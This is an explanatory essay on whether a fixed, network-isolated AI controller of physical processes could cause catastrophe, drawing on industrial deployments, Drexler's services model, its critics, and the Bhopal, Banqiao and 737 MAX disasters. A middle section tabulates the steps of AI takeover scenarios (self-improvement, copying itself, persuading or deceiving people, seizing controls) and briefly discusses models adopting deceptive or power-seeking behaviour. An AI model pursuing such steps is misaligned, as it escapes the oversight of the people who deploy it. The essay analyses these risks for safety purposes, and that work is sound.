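# Could an AI system that controls physical processes cause a catastrophe if it cannot modify itself or communicate freely?

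## How AI systems control physical processes

Factories, power grids, buildings and vehicles depend on automatic controllers, devices that measure a physical process and adjust it without waiting for a person. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote all the rules these controllers followed. Over the past decade, some companies have used artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, mainly neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on data.

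Some writers argue that an AI system can safely command machinery if it cannot change itself and has no unfiltered contact with networks, other AI systems or people. Others answer that such a system can still fail because of unintended behaviour, unnoticed physical connections or falsified signals. Much of the disagreement is about what inputs the system receives, what it can move, and whether a person checks its commands before the machinery carries them out.

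### The control loop

Engineers use the term "operational technology" for programmable equipment that monitors or changes physical processes. NIST, the US standards agency, includes industrial control, building automation and transport systems under the term in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The basic unit of operational technology is the control loop, in which a controller repeatedly reads sensors, computes a command and sends it to equipment.

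Take a chemical reactor. A reaction inside a steel vessel gives off heat, and coolant flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. One cycle of the loop goes as follows:

1. A sensor, here a thermometer in the vessel, measures the temperature and sends the reading to the controller.
2. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the value that the operators want, say 80 °C.
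3. From the difference it computes a command: how far to open the coolant valve.
4. An actuator, a device that turns a command into physical change, moves the valve.
5. The coolant flow changes, the temperature responds after a delay, and the sensor takes its next reading.

According to NIST, control loops have cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Automatic controllers exist partly because some processes need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably supply.

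A heat balance shows what the controller is up against. If $T$ is the temperature of the contents, $C$ their heat capacity and $u$ the valve opening (0 for shut, 1 for fully open), then

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q_{\text{reaction}}(T) - Q_{\text{cooling}}(T,u).$$

The controller can set only $u$. Most reactions speed up as they get warmer, so $Q_{\text{reaction}}$ grows with $T$, and a minute of too little cooling makes the reaction harder to control in the next minute.

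Ordinary controllers choose $u$ by a formula. The most common is PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, which adjusts the valve based on how far the temperature is from the set point, how much error has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer can look up and change its three coefficients.

An AI controller puts a neural network in place of the formula:

$$u_t = \pi_\theta(o_t).$$

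Here $o_t$ is everything the network receives at time $t$, such as the temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to its inputs. In reinforcement learning, the training method most relevant here, an algorithm tries many valve movements, usually on a simulated reactor, scores the results (close to 80 °C is good, wasted coolant is bad) and adjusts the weights to favour the movements that scored well. A fixed model's weights do not change while it is in service, but its commands still vary from second to second because $o_t$ does.

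The network can also control the valve indirectly. NIST describes nested loops, in which one loop supplies the set point for another. An AI system might choose a target temperature for the cooling jacket and leave a PID loop to work the valve. The AI would then act more slowly and less directly, but it would still determine what the hardware does. The simpler arrangement, in which a fixed model reads only the reactor's own instruments and commands the coolant valve directly, is enough for most of the argument.

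### From advice to autonomy

Suppose the network computes that the valve should open from 40 to 55 per cent. What happens next depends on how much control the plant's owners have delegated to the network.

| Degree of autonomy | What happens to the 55 per cent | Physical authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An operator reads the figure and, if she agrees, sets the valve herself | No |
| Approval of each action | The system prepares the command and sends it only when she confirms | No |
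| Supervised autonomy | The valve moves at once; she watches and can interrupt or take over | Yes |
| Full autonomy | The valve moves at once; nobody watches routinely, and only built-in limits hold the command back | Yes |

Physical authority is the power to change a physical process through commands that take effect without a person approving each one. It begins at the third row of the table. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, makes the same distinction. It calls required approval "human-in-the-loop" and supervised autonomy "human-on-the-loop", and treats the difference between them as the crucial one. It also describes a "human-in-command" mode, in which people set the goals and limits within which the AI operates. This mode can be combined with any row of the table.

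An operator who can interrupt an AI system can prevent harm only if there is enough time to act between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. Requiring her approval avoids this problem because the system cannot act until she agrees, but it is practical only for slow decisions. She can consider a valve setting every 15 minutes but not every second, so the owner of a fast process has to either grant the AI physical authority or keep it out of that control loop.

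### Present deployments

One of the better-described cases is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, a job that conventional control had not fully solved. A reinforcement-learning model now controls both valves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk on the rollout by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. Engineers first trained the model on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The model got direct control only after that, and only within rule-based limits. The plant's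 existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could still switch the model off. In the table's terms, the plant went from advice to supervised autonomy.

The first long run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After almost a year of further field testing, Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that co-developed the algorithm, announced that the plant had formally adopted it. According to Sakura, the algorithm has now run for more than four years without model-related problems, using about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. These figures come from the user and the vendor, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. There is no report of an independent check in either account.

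Yokogawa describes the model as "self-learning", which could mislead, because the learning took place on the simulator. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with interviews, a new version went into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and staff were preparing another, with the option of going back to the old one if it failed. So people build and install each version, and nothing in the case study suggests that the weights change while the column is running. Neither account lists the model's inputs, though they must at least include the liquid level, which the model aims to hold within 5 per cent of its target.

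According to the interviews, operators telephoned a member of the production team several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff later came to see these moves as know-how worth learning from. But an operator who sees a strange valve movement for the first time cannot easily tell whether it is an improvement or a fault, and under supervised autonomy the AI has already moved the valve before the operator can judge the move.

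Google uses an AI system to cool its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, dates the first version to 2016, when the system made recommendations and people carried them out. In 2018 it took direct control of equipment that includes fans and ventilation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google's engineers, quoted in CFOtech's *Google reveals AI system taking charge*, said that every five minutes a system in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then picks the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints and sends the commands to the data centre. MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling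 System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* explains that the local control system checks the commands a second time, against its own list of limits.

The engineers said in MediaPost that they stopped using the system only for advice because acting on its recommendations took too much operator effort and supervision. Saving labour will therefore be a motive for removing the person who approves recommendations wherever they are frequent and usually good.

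According to a press report reposted as MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*, the energy saving rose from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent over nine months and was expected to rise further as training data accumulated. The source is weak, but if it is right, the model's weights were fixed at most between rounds of training. The model was also not isolated, since its commands travelled from the cloud to the building. The published detail is from 2018. A September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), notes that operators of the largest data centres later used comparable methods to tune cooling set points and detect unreasonable operating conditions.

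Some industrial devices contain much smaller models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partner agencies from six other countries, reports that some modern local controllers run lightweight, pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a process in a known safe state. Of the cases here, these come closest to the fixed, isolated controller in the argument, because training ends before the device is put to use and the device can work from local measurements. But CISA notes that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, and it tells buyers to ask whether the product can run without one.

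Driverless taxis are a familiar example of AI controlling a physical process. The software uses data from cameras and other sensors to adjust steering and braking many times a second, too fast for a person to approve each command. The company that runs the cars provides new versions of the software.

There is less evidence of AI controlling power grids. Sharma and Pursiainen present millisecond load balancing as the natural place for full autonomy because people cannot react that fast, but they offer it as an illustration, not a report on a working installation. CISA mentions vendors' models that predict grid frequency, but a prediction does not by itself control equipment. Automation without AI has long controlled parts of the grid. NIST describes protective relays and similar devices whose local programming lets them act without instructions from the control centre. Delegating physical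 control to a device therefore predates AI, but using a learned model changes how well people can predict what the device will do.

Official advice is more cautious than practice at Yokkaichi. CISA recommends that operators limit active AI control of such equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. In the agencies' survey of current uses, companies typically use large language models on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant, and the models closer to the machinery are mostly small predictive ones.

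### Catastrophic and existential harm

Whether such a controller could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how much harm counts as one. Here, catastrophic harm means thousands of deaths, or the loss for weeks of a service that millions of people depend on. Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of civilisation or of human control over the future.

The second definition follows a common division. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over the long-term future. The last two count as existential only because they are permanent. A disaster that kills a large part of the world's population is not existential on these terms if the survivors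 can rebuild and still govern themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that evidence for severe disruption is not in itself evidence for an existential outcome, which requires a separate explanation of why intervention and recovery would fail.

Legal thresholds can be far lower. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a policy archive's copy of the text, uses the term for a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislators chose the casualty threshold and changed it while considering the bill. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version gives it as more than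 100 people.

The law is also narrower than one would expect from its numbers. It applies only to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and only to three kinds of conduct. The first is giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user.

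If the AI-controlled reactor overheated, burst and killed 60 people, the death toll would exceed California's figure but fall far short of thousands, and the accident would not threaten humanity's survival. The event would very probably not qualify under the California statute anyway, because a small network trained to work one valve is not a frontier model, and an accidental overheating is hard to describe as murder or as an escape from control.

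## The argument that a fixed and isolated AI cannot cause a catastrophe

Someone who thinks it is safe to let a fixed, isolated AI control a reactor can accept that the reactor might burst and cause the 60 deaths, but still believe that the harm would go no further.

The strongest version of the argument treats the controller as one more component, like a pump. Engineers know what happens when the coolant valve is in its worst position and can size the relief valve to match. They can test the controller on thousands of simulated disturbances before they install it, and because its weights do not change afterwards, what they learned in testing remains true. With no outside connection, the controller cannot receive instructions from hackers, copy itself to another plant or talk anyone into helping it, and a mistake in one reactor cannot spread to the next. On this view, the only remaining risk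 is that of ordinary industrial accidents, which companies and governments already know how to investigate and clean up after.

Set out in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: The equipment that a system commands limits the harm it can do directly.
- Premise 2: A system that cannot modify itself stays the system that its engineers tested.
- Premise 3: Without free communication, a system's failures cannot spread, it cannot coordinate with other systems, and hostile instructions cannot reach it.
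- Conclusion: Any harm stays local and recoverable.

The word "directly" in Premise 1 matters because an AI system could also do harm by getting people or other machines to act for it. Only the lack of communication in Premise 3 rules that out.

Premise 3 also carries an assumption about probability. Suppose that several plants run copies of the same controller, and that each copy has a chance $p$ of 1 in 10,000 of failing dangerously on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that three particular plants fail on the same day is

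$$p^3 = 10^{-12},$$

or one in a trillion. If a single cause can make all three fail, the chance could be nearly as high as $p$ itself. Cutting the connections between the plants removes some shared causes, but the copies still have the same weights and will respond in the same way to the same readings.

Even if all three premises are true, a local accident could still be a catastrophe, because an accident at a dangerous enough site could kill thousands of people without spreading. To rule this out, the argument must also assume that no single installation can do that much damage. The argument is stronger when applied to existential catastrophe, because the rest of the world could recover from a disaster at one site.

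### AI as a service

The premises come from different writers, most of whom were discussing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) rather than AI that controls physical processes. The idea of AI as a component comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) observes that studies of superintelligence usually picture a rational agent pursuing its own goals, and that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He thinks the AI that laboratories actually develop looks quite different.

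Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI systems as services, which do roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His example is a translation program. To translate well, it might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator has. But it is still a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and he sees no reason to call it an agent.

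Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. He says that, in principle, the expert could still solve those problems with the ability to learn switched off. Machine learning already works this way, since developers first train the software and then apply the finished version. This is the best support in his work for Premise 2, because it means that a system can be very capable and still remain fixed while in use.

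He expects the technology to keep improving as developers, with more and more help from AI, produce better services, including the service of developing new services. This improvement happens in research and development, not inside a product that improves itself. He also does not want to ban agents, and he counts driverless cars as agents with bounded tasks and goals. He worries about a reinforcement-learning system that someone deploys to maximise money, with read and write access to the internet and no checks.

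Drexler's later *Role Architectures* describes how such systems could handle large projects through an "open agency", in which AI systems fill separate roles in proposing, evaluating and carrying out plans, while people make the choices. Suppose a company wants to replace the reactor's cooling system. Several models propose designs, others look for flaws in them, and a manager picks one. Other systems then do the work in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget, and the manager can revise the plan as results come in. Every model works on an "episodic" task, meaning that it gets specified inputs, has a limited set of possible actions, and starts afresh the next time. Drexler thinks such an arrangement could use models that sometimes make serious mistakes, because little depends on any single proposal or action.

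This is a different kind of safety from the one the three premises describe. In an open agency, people review the important steps, so the AI has little physical authority over them. Drexler can require this review because, as he says in the talk, strategy unfolds slowly enough for decision makers to choose among options. A reactor controller that moves a valve every second leaves no time for any of this. It can have the bounded task and the fixed weights but not the critics and the manager, so Drexler's work supports the argument less in fast control loops than it first seems to.

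### Stateless parts and filtered hardware

Drexler's proposal reminded software engineers of "stateless microservices", the small programs into which large internet companies often divide their software. These programs exchange messages in a fixed format and keep nothing from one request to the next. Participants in the online forums where much of this debate took place argued that AI could work the same way. A model would receive a task and the necessary data, produce an output and keep no memory of the session. A separate checker would first reject any input that did not resemble the training data.

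Gerald Monroe, a frequent commenter on these forums, proposes to divide the work among thousands of temporary AI instances, validate every subtask and filter the information that reaches each instance. He thinks statelessness makes such systems reliable. He wants to build powerful AI as fast as possible and, if some other AI gets out of control, to send the reliable systems to destroy it.

A program is easier to debug and test if its output depends only on its current input, because an engineer can reproduce a failure by giving it the same input again. If the output also depends on months of accumulated data, she has to reconstruct that data first, and testers could never have tried every possible history in advance.

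A controller cannot get the full benefit of having its memory cleared, though, because its past actions still affect the physical process. The current temperature in a reactor, for example, depends on earlier valve positions. A network that keeps no data between cycles can still make a series of small errors, each reasonable given the readings at that moment, while heat builds up in the vessel.

Others on the forums would enforce the restrictions in hardware. The most detailed design stores the AI's program in read-only memory, which technicians can rewrite only with an external tool, and the AI's working memory empties whenever the power goes off. A custom switch on the network cable drops any incoming or outgoing packet that lacks outside approval. Three identical processors run in step, and a separate circuit restarts the machine if their outputs differ. Simple microprocessors with no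 AI cut the power if they detect odd behaviour, such as repeated requests for forbidden information or a jump in electricity use.

This design would be a serious obstacle to tampering, whether by an outsider or by the AI itself, but it would do less about bad judgement. Three identical processors will catch a random hardware fault in one of them, but if the network has learned to open the valve too late, all three will give the same late command. The design also relies on a guess that advanced AI will need rare, specialised chips that governments can regulate. The small models that, according to CISA, already run in some industrial controllers don't need such chips, so companies using them would have to adopt the restrictions voluntarily.

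### Systems that learn from feedback

Gordon Worley uses control theory to argue for a similar policy. His essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* distinguishes open-loop systems, whose outputs have no effect on their inputs, from closed-loop systems, whose outputs feed back into their inputs. An open-loop paperclip machine that makes too few paperclips keeps making too few until somebody improves it, while a closed-loop machine can detect the shortfall and change what it does. Worley thinks the open-loop machine is less likely to pose an existential threat, because whoever improves it has a chance to ask whether the improvement is a good idea. He would restrict AI that can change its behaviour without a training process that involves a human.

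Taken literally, the textbook terms put the reactor controller on the wrong side of the line, because each valve movement affects its next temperature reading. Worley's actual concern is a second loop, in which results change the controller itself. With $r_t$ as a score for how well the last action worked and $L$ as the learning rule, the difference is

$$u_t = \pi_\theta(o_t) \quad\text{(fixed model)}, \qquad u_t = \pi_{\theta_t}(o_t),\ \ \theta_{t+1} = L(\theta_t, o_t, u_t, r_t) \quad\text{(learning in service)}.$$

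Both controllers respond to the temperature, but only the learning controller's weights $\theta$ change, so its response to 85 °C next month may differ from the one the engineers tested. One commenter on the essay pointed out that process plants have used neural networks in closed loops since the mid-1990s, with limits on how far and how fast the controller may move anything. A ban on all feedback would prohibit these systems too.

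Worley raises several sound objections to his own proposal. No physical system is completely open-loop, and someone can build a closed-loop system by joining two open-loop ones. For example, a fixed controller could run the valve while a fixed planning program looks at each week's output and resets the controller's target. Neither program changes, but the plant's behaviour shifts from week to week in response to results. Similarly, a language model with a memory behaves differently as its stored text changes, even though its weights stay the same. People might also mistake a dangerous closed-loop system for an open-loop one until it was too late to stop it. Human developers will also keep improving open-loop systems, and might make them dangerous.

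He still favours a moratorium, which he guesses might make humanity "20% safer". When a reader asked whether a language model without memory counts as open-loop, he answered that it does in a sense, and that the distinction between open and closed is in practice a matter of degree. The less a model can respond to feedback, the fewer chances it has to behave unexpectedly outside its training conditions. This claim about relative existential risk gives Premise 2 some support, but a system that is safer than the alternative could still kill thousands of people.

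### What the restrictions remove from takeover scenarios

The restrictions look most convincing beside the classic stories in which an AI takes over the world. These stories differ in detail but draw on a common stock of steps:

| Step | What the AI needs for it | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes far more capable than it was at release | A way to change its own weights or code | Fixed weights and code |
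| It follows a plan for weeks or months | Memory that lasts between tasks | Clearing its memory after each task |
| It runs on many computers at once | A route for copying itself | Restricted communication |
| It persuades, deceives or pays people to help | A channel to those people | Restricted communication |
| It seizes factories, weapons or laboratories | A connection to their controls | Restricted communication |
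| It does physical harm | Actuators | Nothing, if it already commands dangerous equipment |

Copying is easy to overlook because the stories tend to refer to "the AI" in the singular. According to *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, an essay on how the early predictions turned out, the phrase always meant many copies, so well coordinated that it made sense to regard them as one agent. An AI confined to one industrial computer, with no outside connection, cannot become many copies.

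The role of memory is less certain. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* suggests that a single forward pass, meaning one run of an input through the network, is not enough for a language model to find an effective plan to defeat humanity. The model would have to write out intermediate steps and read them back. If so, a system with no scratch space and no memory could not work out such a plan. But this is one of a set of hypotheses to which the essay gives only about a 20 per cent chance, assuming AI with general human-level abilities arrives before 2030.

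A takeover would be very hard for an AI confined in all these ways. But physical harm, the last row of the table, does not require the other five steps. A reactor can overheat because the AI controlling it responds badly to an unusual reading, even if the AI has no plan, copies or accomplices. The restrictions therefore protect much more against takeover than against accidents, and the best-known reasons for fearing existential catastrophe are mostly about takeover.

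### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks that dividing AI into services fails to address the real problem. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he replies to an imaginary Drexler and warns that he may have the real one wrong. He expects that either the services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to be dangerous by itself. In the second case, its makers would still face the whole problem of getting a powerful AI to do what they intend.

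"Too weak to matter" here means too weak to end the danger from AI in general. Soares doubts that people with narrow AI services could do that, because he expects other people's undivided systems to race ahead and destroy the world first. A company that wants to save steam isn't trying to end that danger. If the Yokkaichi model lacks the heart of intelligence, that is good for the plant's neighbours, so this half of the objection is close to a concession where narrow controllers are concerned.

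The other half matters if a company puts a highly capable general model in charge of a plant. Drexler responded to a forum discussion that quoted Soares's passage. His reply, collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, was that "there's no assumption that intelligence must be limited". He said the objection confused the services model with his separate argument about collusion between AI systems. In *Role Architectures*, he accepts a single powerful model filling every role. He wants to limit the task and the time and resources for doing it, and he says elsewhere in his replies that systems with such limits can still excel at engineering design and strategic planning.

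Drexler and Soares disagree about whether a very capable model will keep to its role. Drexler argues that training a language model to predict text does not give it preferences about the world. But he admits that such a model can easily play a deceptive or power-seeking character from the stories in its training data, and that further training on human ratings might give it strong preferences. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise at some point, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not.

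Keeping the system fixed answers part of Soares's worry. He expects much of an AI's growth in ability to come from sources other than training, just as most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. A system with fixed weights and no lasting memory cannot accumulate that kind of growth. But if a model is already dangerous when training ends, Premise 2 guarantees only that it will stay dangerous, and safety depends on whether the tests found the problem.

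Others doubt that advanced AI will come in separate parts. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times but remained sceptical of many of its conclusions, as he explained in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In a later correction, printed by the blog Astral Codex Ten in *Open Thread 208*, Ngo said that he expects unified systems without Drexler's modularity. The essay on ChatGPT-4 agrees, citing the fact that all copies of the chatbot are identical. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the essay also notes that the copies do not persist independently and that OpenAI starts and stops them as needed. Drexler also had roughly this arrangement in mind, with one model doing many short, separate jobs.

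### The objection from competition

A company might accept the whole argument and still not keep its AI fixed and isolated. Memory lets a system build on earlier work, and a network connection gives it fresh data and lets its makers repair it remotely. Drexler himself says that the limits on language models "can readily be broken" by adding long-term memory, and that some tasks require it. One of his examples is an engineering model that adds each new design to a shared library. He wants people to be able to read and audit whatever such a system stores, but he expects that this may reduce performance and leaves open by how much.

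*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes the point more generally, treating it as inevitable that people will turn systems that only answer questions into systems that act. It quotes Drexler's admission that "dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". Drexler presents his model as a safer option that people could choose, but he does not predict that everyone will choose it.

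There is also commercial pressure to add memory. When Drexler wrote *Role Architectures*, a chatbot normally began every conversation from the same starting point. By March 2025, OpenAI had released an interface for software developers that keeps data between requests. The newsletter *Bits and Bobs 3/17/25* (2025) interpreted this as an attempt to make it harder for customers to switch to a competitor. If this one commentator's guess is right, a company may add memory even where the customer's task does not need it.

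Defenders of stateless design reply that companies will settle on simple, stateless parts because nothing else will be reliable enough to sell. A customer who wants an AI to check a bridge design or replace the brakes on a car will tolerate almost no errors, and developers cannot easily debug a system whose behaviour depends on everything that has happened to it. One engineer who builds with AI agents offers some support for this view. In *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, a blog post of February 2026, he reports that the agents he has worked with are most useful when the task is well defined and they have few tools.

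But statelessness does not by itself make a model reliable. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents that developers build from language models, lists statelessness, randomness and sensitivity to wording among their defects. According to the paper, adding memory and tools does not fix these problems. A microservice is dependable partly because it is a short program that an engineer can read, whereas a language model is a very large network that no engineer can read in that way, even if it retains nothing after each task.

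Industrial practice so far provides some support for both sides. The Yokkaichi model apparently stays fixed between versions, while Google's cooling system relied on a connection to the cloud. One of Worley's readers called his moratorium a non-starter because it achieves safety by crippling the AI. Worley replied that most AI safety policies do this, and that he meant the moratorium as a rule for governments to impose. Such a rule would at least not rely on each company to give up a useful feature while its competitors keep theirs.

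## How much harm physical authority allows

An AI with physical authority can command equipment regardless of what a company decides about its memory and network connections. According to Premise 1, that equipment limits the harm the AI can do directly. This is true almost by definition, since a controller that can only adjust a coolant valve cannot open a dam. But the limit may be very high, and an engineer cannot determine it by examining only the valve.

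### What sets the limit

The limit depends on four quantities:

- Which commands the equipment accepts. If a valve has a mechanical stop at 10 per cent open, no command can shut off the coolant completely.
- How fast the commands take effect. A valve that needs two minutes to close gives the operators two minutes in which to notice.
- How much energy or toxic material is present.
- How long passes before a person or a safety device intervenes.

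For a toxic release, these combine into a simple bound. Let $M$ be the amount on site, $r$ the fastest rate at which any accepted command can let it out, and $t$ the time from the start of the release until something stops it. The amount released, $R$, then satisfies

$$R \le \min(M,\ r\,t).$$

Suppose a tank holds 40 tonnes and leaks half a tonne a minute. Closing the leak after 10 minutes limits the release to 5 tonnes, but if nobody closes it, the tank empties in 80 minutes. How many people then die depends on where they live and which way the wind blows.

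An actuator's strength hardly affects how much harm it can cause. A motor that turns a valve on a reaction vessel may use less power than a kettle, because the heat that bursts the vessel comes from the chemicals inside. Similarly, when a motor opens a sluice gate, the energy of the flood comes from the lake behind it.

A system can also do harm by failing to give a command. Sharma and Pursiainen count such errors of omission, alongside wrong actions, among the central weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure. If the reaction speeds up and the controller leaves the coolant valve where it is, a filter that blocks dangerous commands would not help, because the controller has not sent one.

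### Bhopal and Banqiao

Two disasters show that a single installation can kill thousands of people, contrary to what the argument has to assume. Neither involved AI.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank held roughly 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The reaction sped up as the tank grew warmer, and the pressure opened a relief valve. Over about two hours, most of the contents escaped and drifted across the crowded districts beside the factory. Official counts of the early deaths range from about 2,300 to 3,800. Estimates that include later deaths from the effects of the gas range from about 15,000 to 25,000.

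None of the factory's safeguards stopped the release. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration. A scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was on standby, and too small for a release of that size anyway. A flare tower for burning off gas was out of service because maintenance workers had removed a section of pipe. People still dispute how the water got in. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while others blamed the washing of nearby pipes.

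The Banqiao dam, in the Chinese province of Henan, held back a reservoir of about 500 million cubic metres. In August 1975 the remains of a typhoon dropped more than a metre of rain in three days, and the reservoir overflowed the earth dam and washed it away. The lowest common estimate is about 26,000 deaths, mostly from drowning. Estimates that include the disease and famine that followed reach about 240,000. These figures cover the whole flood, in which some sixty smaller dams also failed.

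Even the lowest figures mean thousands of deaths. Forty tonnes of gas are equally deadly whether a worker with a hose or an AI controller with a valve starts the release, though the disasters provide no evidence of how likely an AI would be to start one. At Bhopal, a controller that ran the refrigeration and the transfer valves might have been able to wet or warm the tank, but one that ran only the packaging line could not have. The owner of such a site therefore has to trace, command by command, which controllers can affect the large stores of energy or poison. Storing less of the poison also reduces the most harm a release could do, however the controller behaves.

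Neither disaster came close to an existential catastrophe, because hundreds of millions of people in each country lived beyond the reach of the gas or the water. Nuclear weapons are a separate case.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), fixed software on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two airliner crashes within five months in 2018 and 2019. MCAS was ordinary automation, not AI. Engineers had written its rules, it did not learn in service, and it needed no connection to anything outside the aircraft. It therefore met the restrictions on self-modification and communication about as well as any controller could.

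The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle was above a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

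The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Once the flaps were in, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS then paused for almost two minutes while the crew had the flaps out, before giving more than 20 further nose-down commands in six minutes. The crew countered each one, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed with a similar fault six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

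MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes this history using internal documents. It also cites an international panel of aviation regulators, which found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to describe the expanded system.

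The larger limit made each activation more dangerous, but repetition was a separate problem. If $d_i$ is the nose-down movement in activation $i$ and $c_i$ is how far the pilots trim back afterwards, the total after $n$ activations is

$$D_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - c_i), \qquad d_i \le 2.5^\circ.$$

The limit applies to the movement from each activation, $d_i$, not to the total. Twenty activations with no response from the pilots would add up to 50 degrees, far more than the stabiliser can physically turn. The only firm limits on the total were therefore the mechanical stop and the pilots' persistence. Even at 0.6 degrees each, five unanswered activations would have moved the stabiliser further than one activation at the new limit.

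Boeing staff had noticed the weak points. According to the House Committee, one engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. The engineers who reviewed the problem considered a false high reading but decided they did not need to redesign the system for it. Another engineer had assured colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty, but it kept operating on both accident flights.

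Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with tighter limits for a military refuelling tanker. It read at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. After the crashes, Boeing planned to give the MAX similar limits. A US aviation official said the revised MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved (Shepardson, 2019).

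According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy. They also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier, so the software was not the only cause.

The crashes fell below this report's threshold for catastrophic harm because an airliner carries hundreds of people, not thousands. The harm also ended when regulators grounded the fleet. The case is more useful as a warning to engineers that limiting the size of each action does not limit the total effect. For example, an AI allowed to change a reactor's coolant valve by only 5 per cent at a time can still close it completely in 20 steps.

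### Protection layers

An engineer defending the AI-controlled reactor could reply that a well-run plant also has protection layers, which are safeguards that can prevent an accident, such as an explosion, even if the controller fails. Suppose the reactor has two. One is a temperature trip, a separate thermometer and switch that stop the feed of chemicals and flood the vessel with cold liquid if it reaches 95 °C. The other is a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open, with a tank behind it to catch what comes out. The tank is essential because a relief valve can work correctly and still release gas into the air, as happened at Bhopal.

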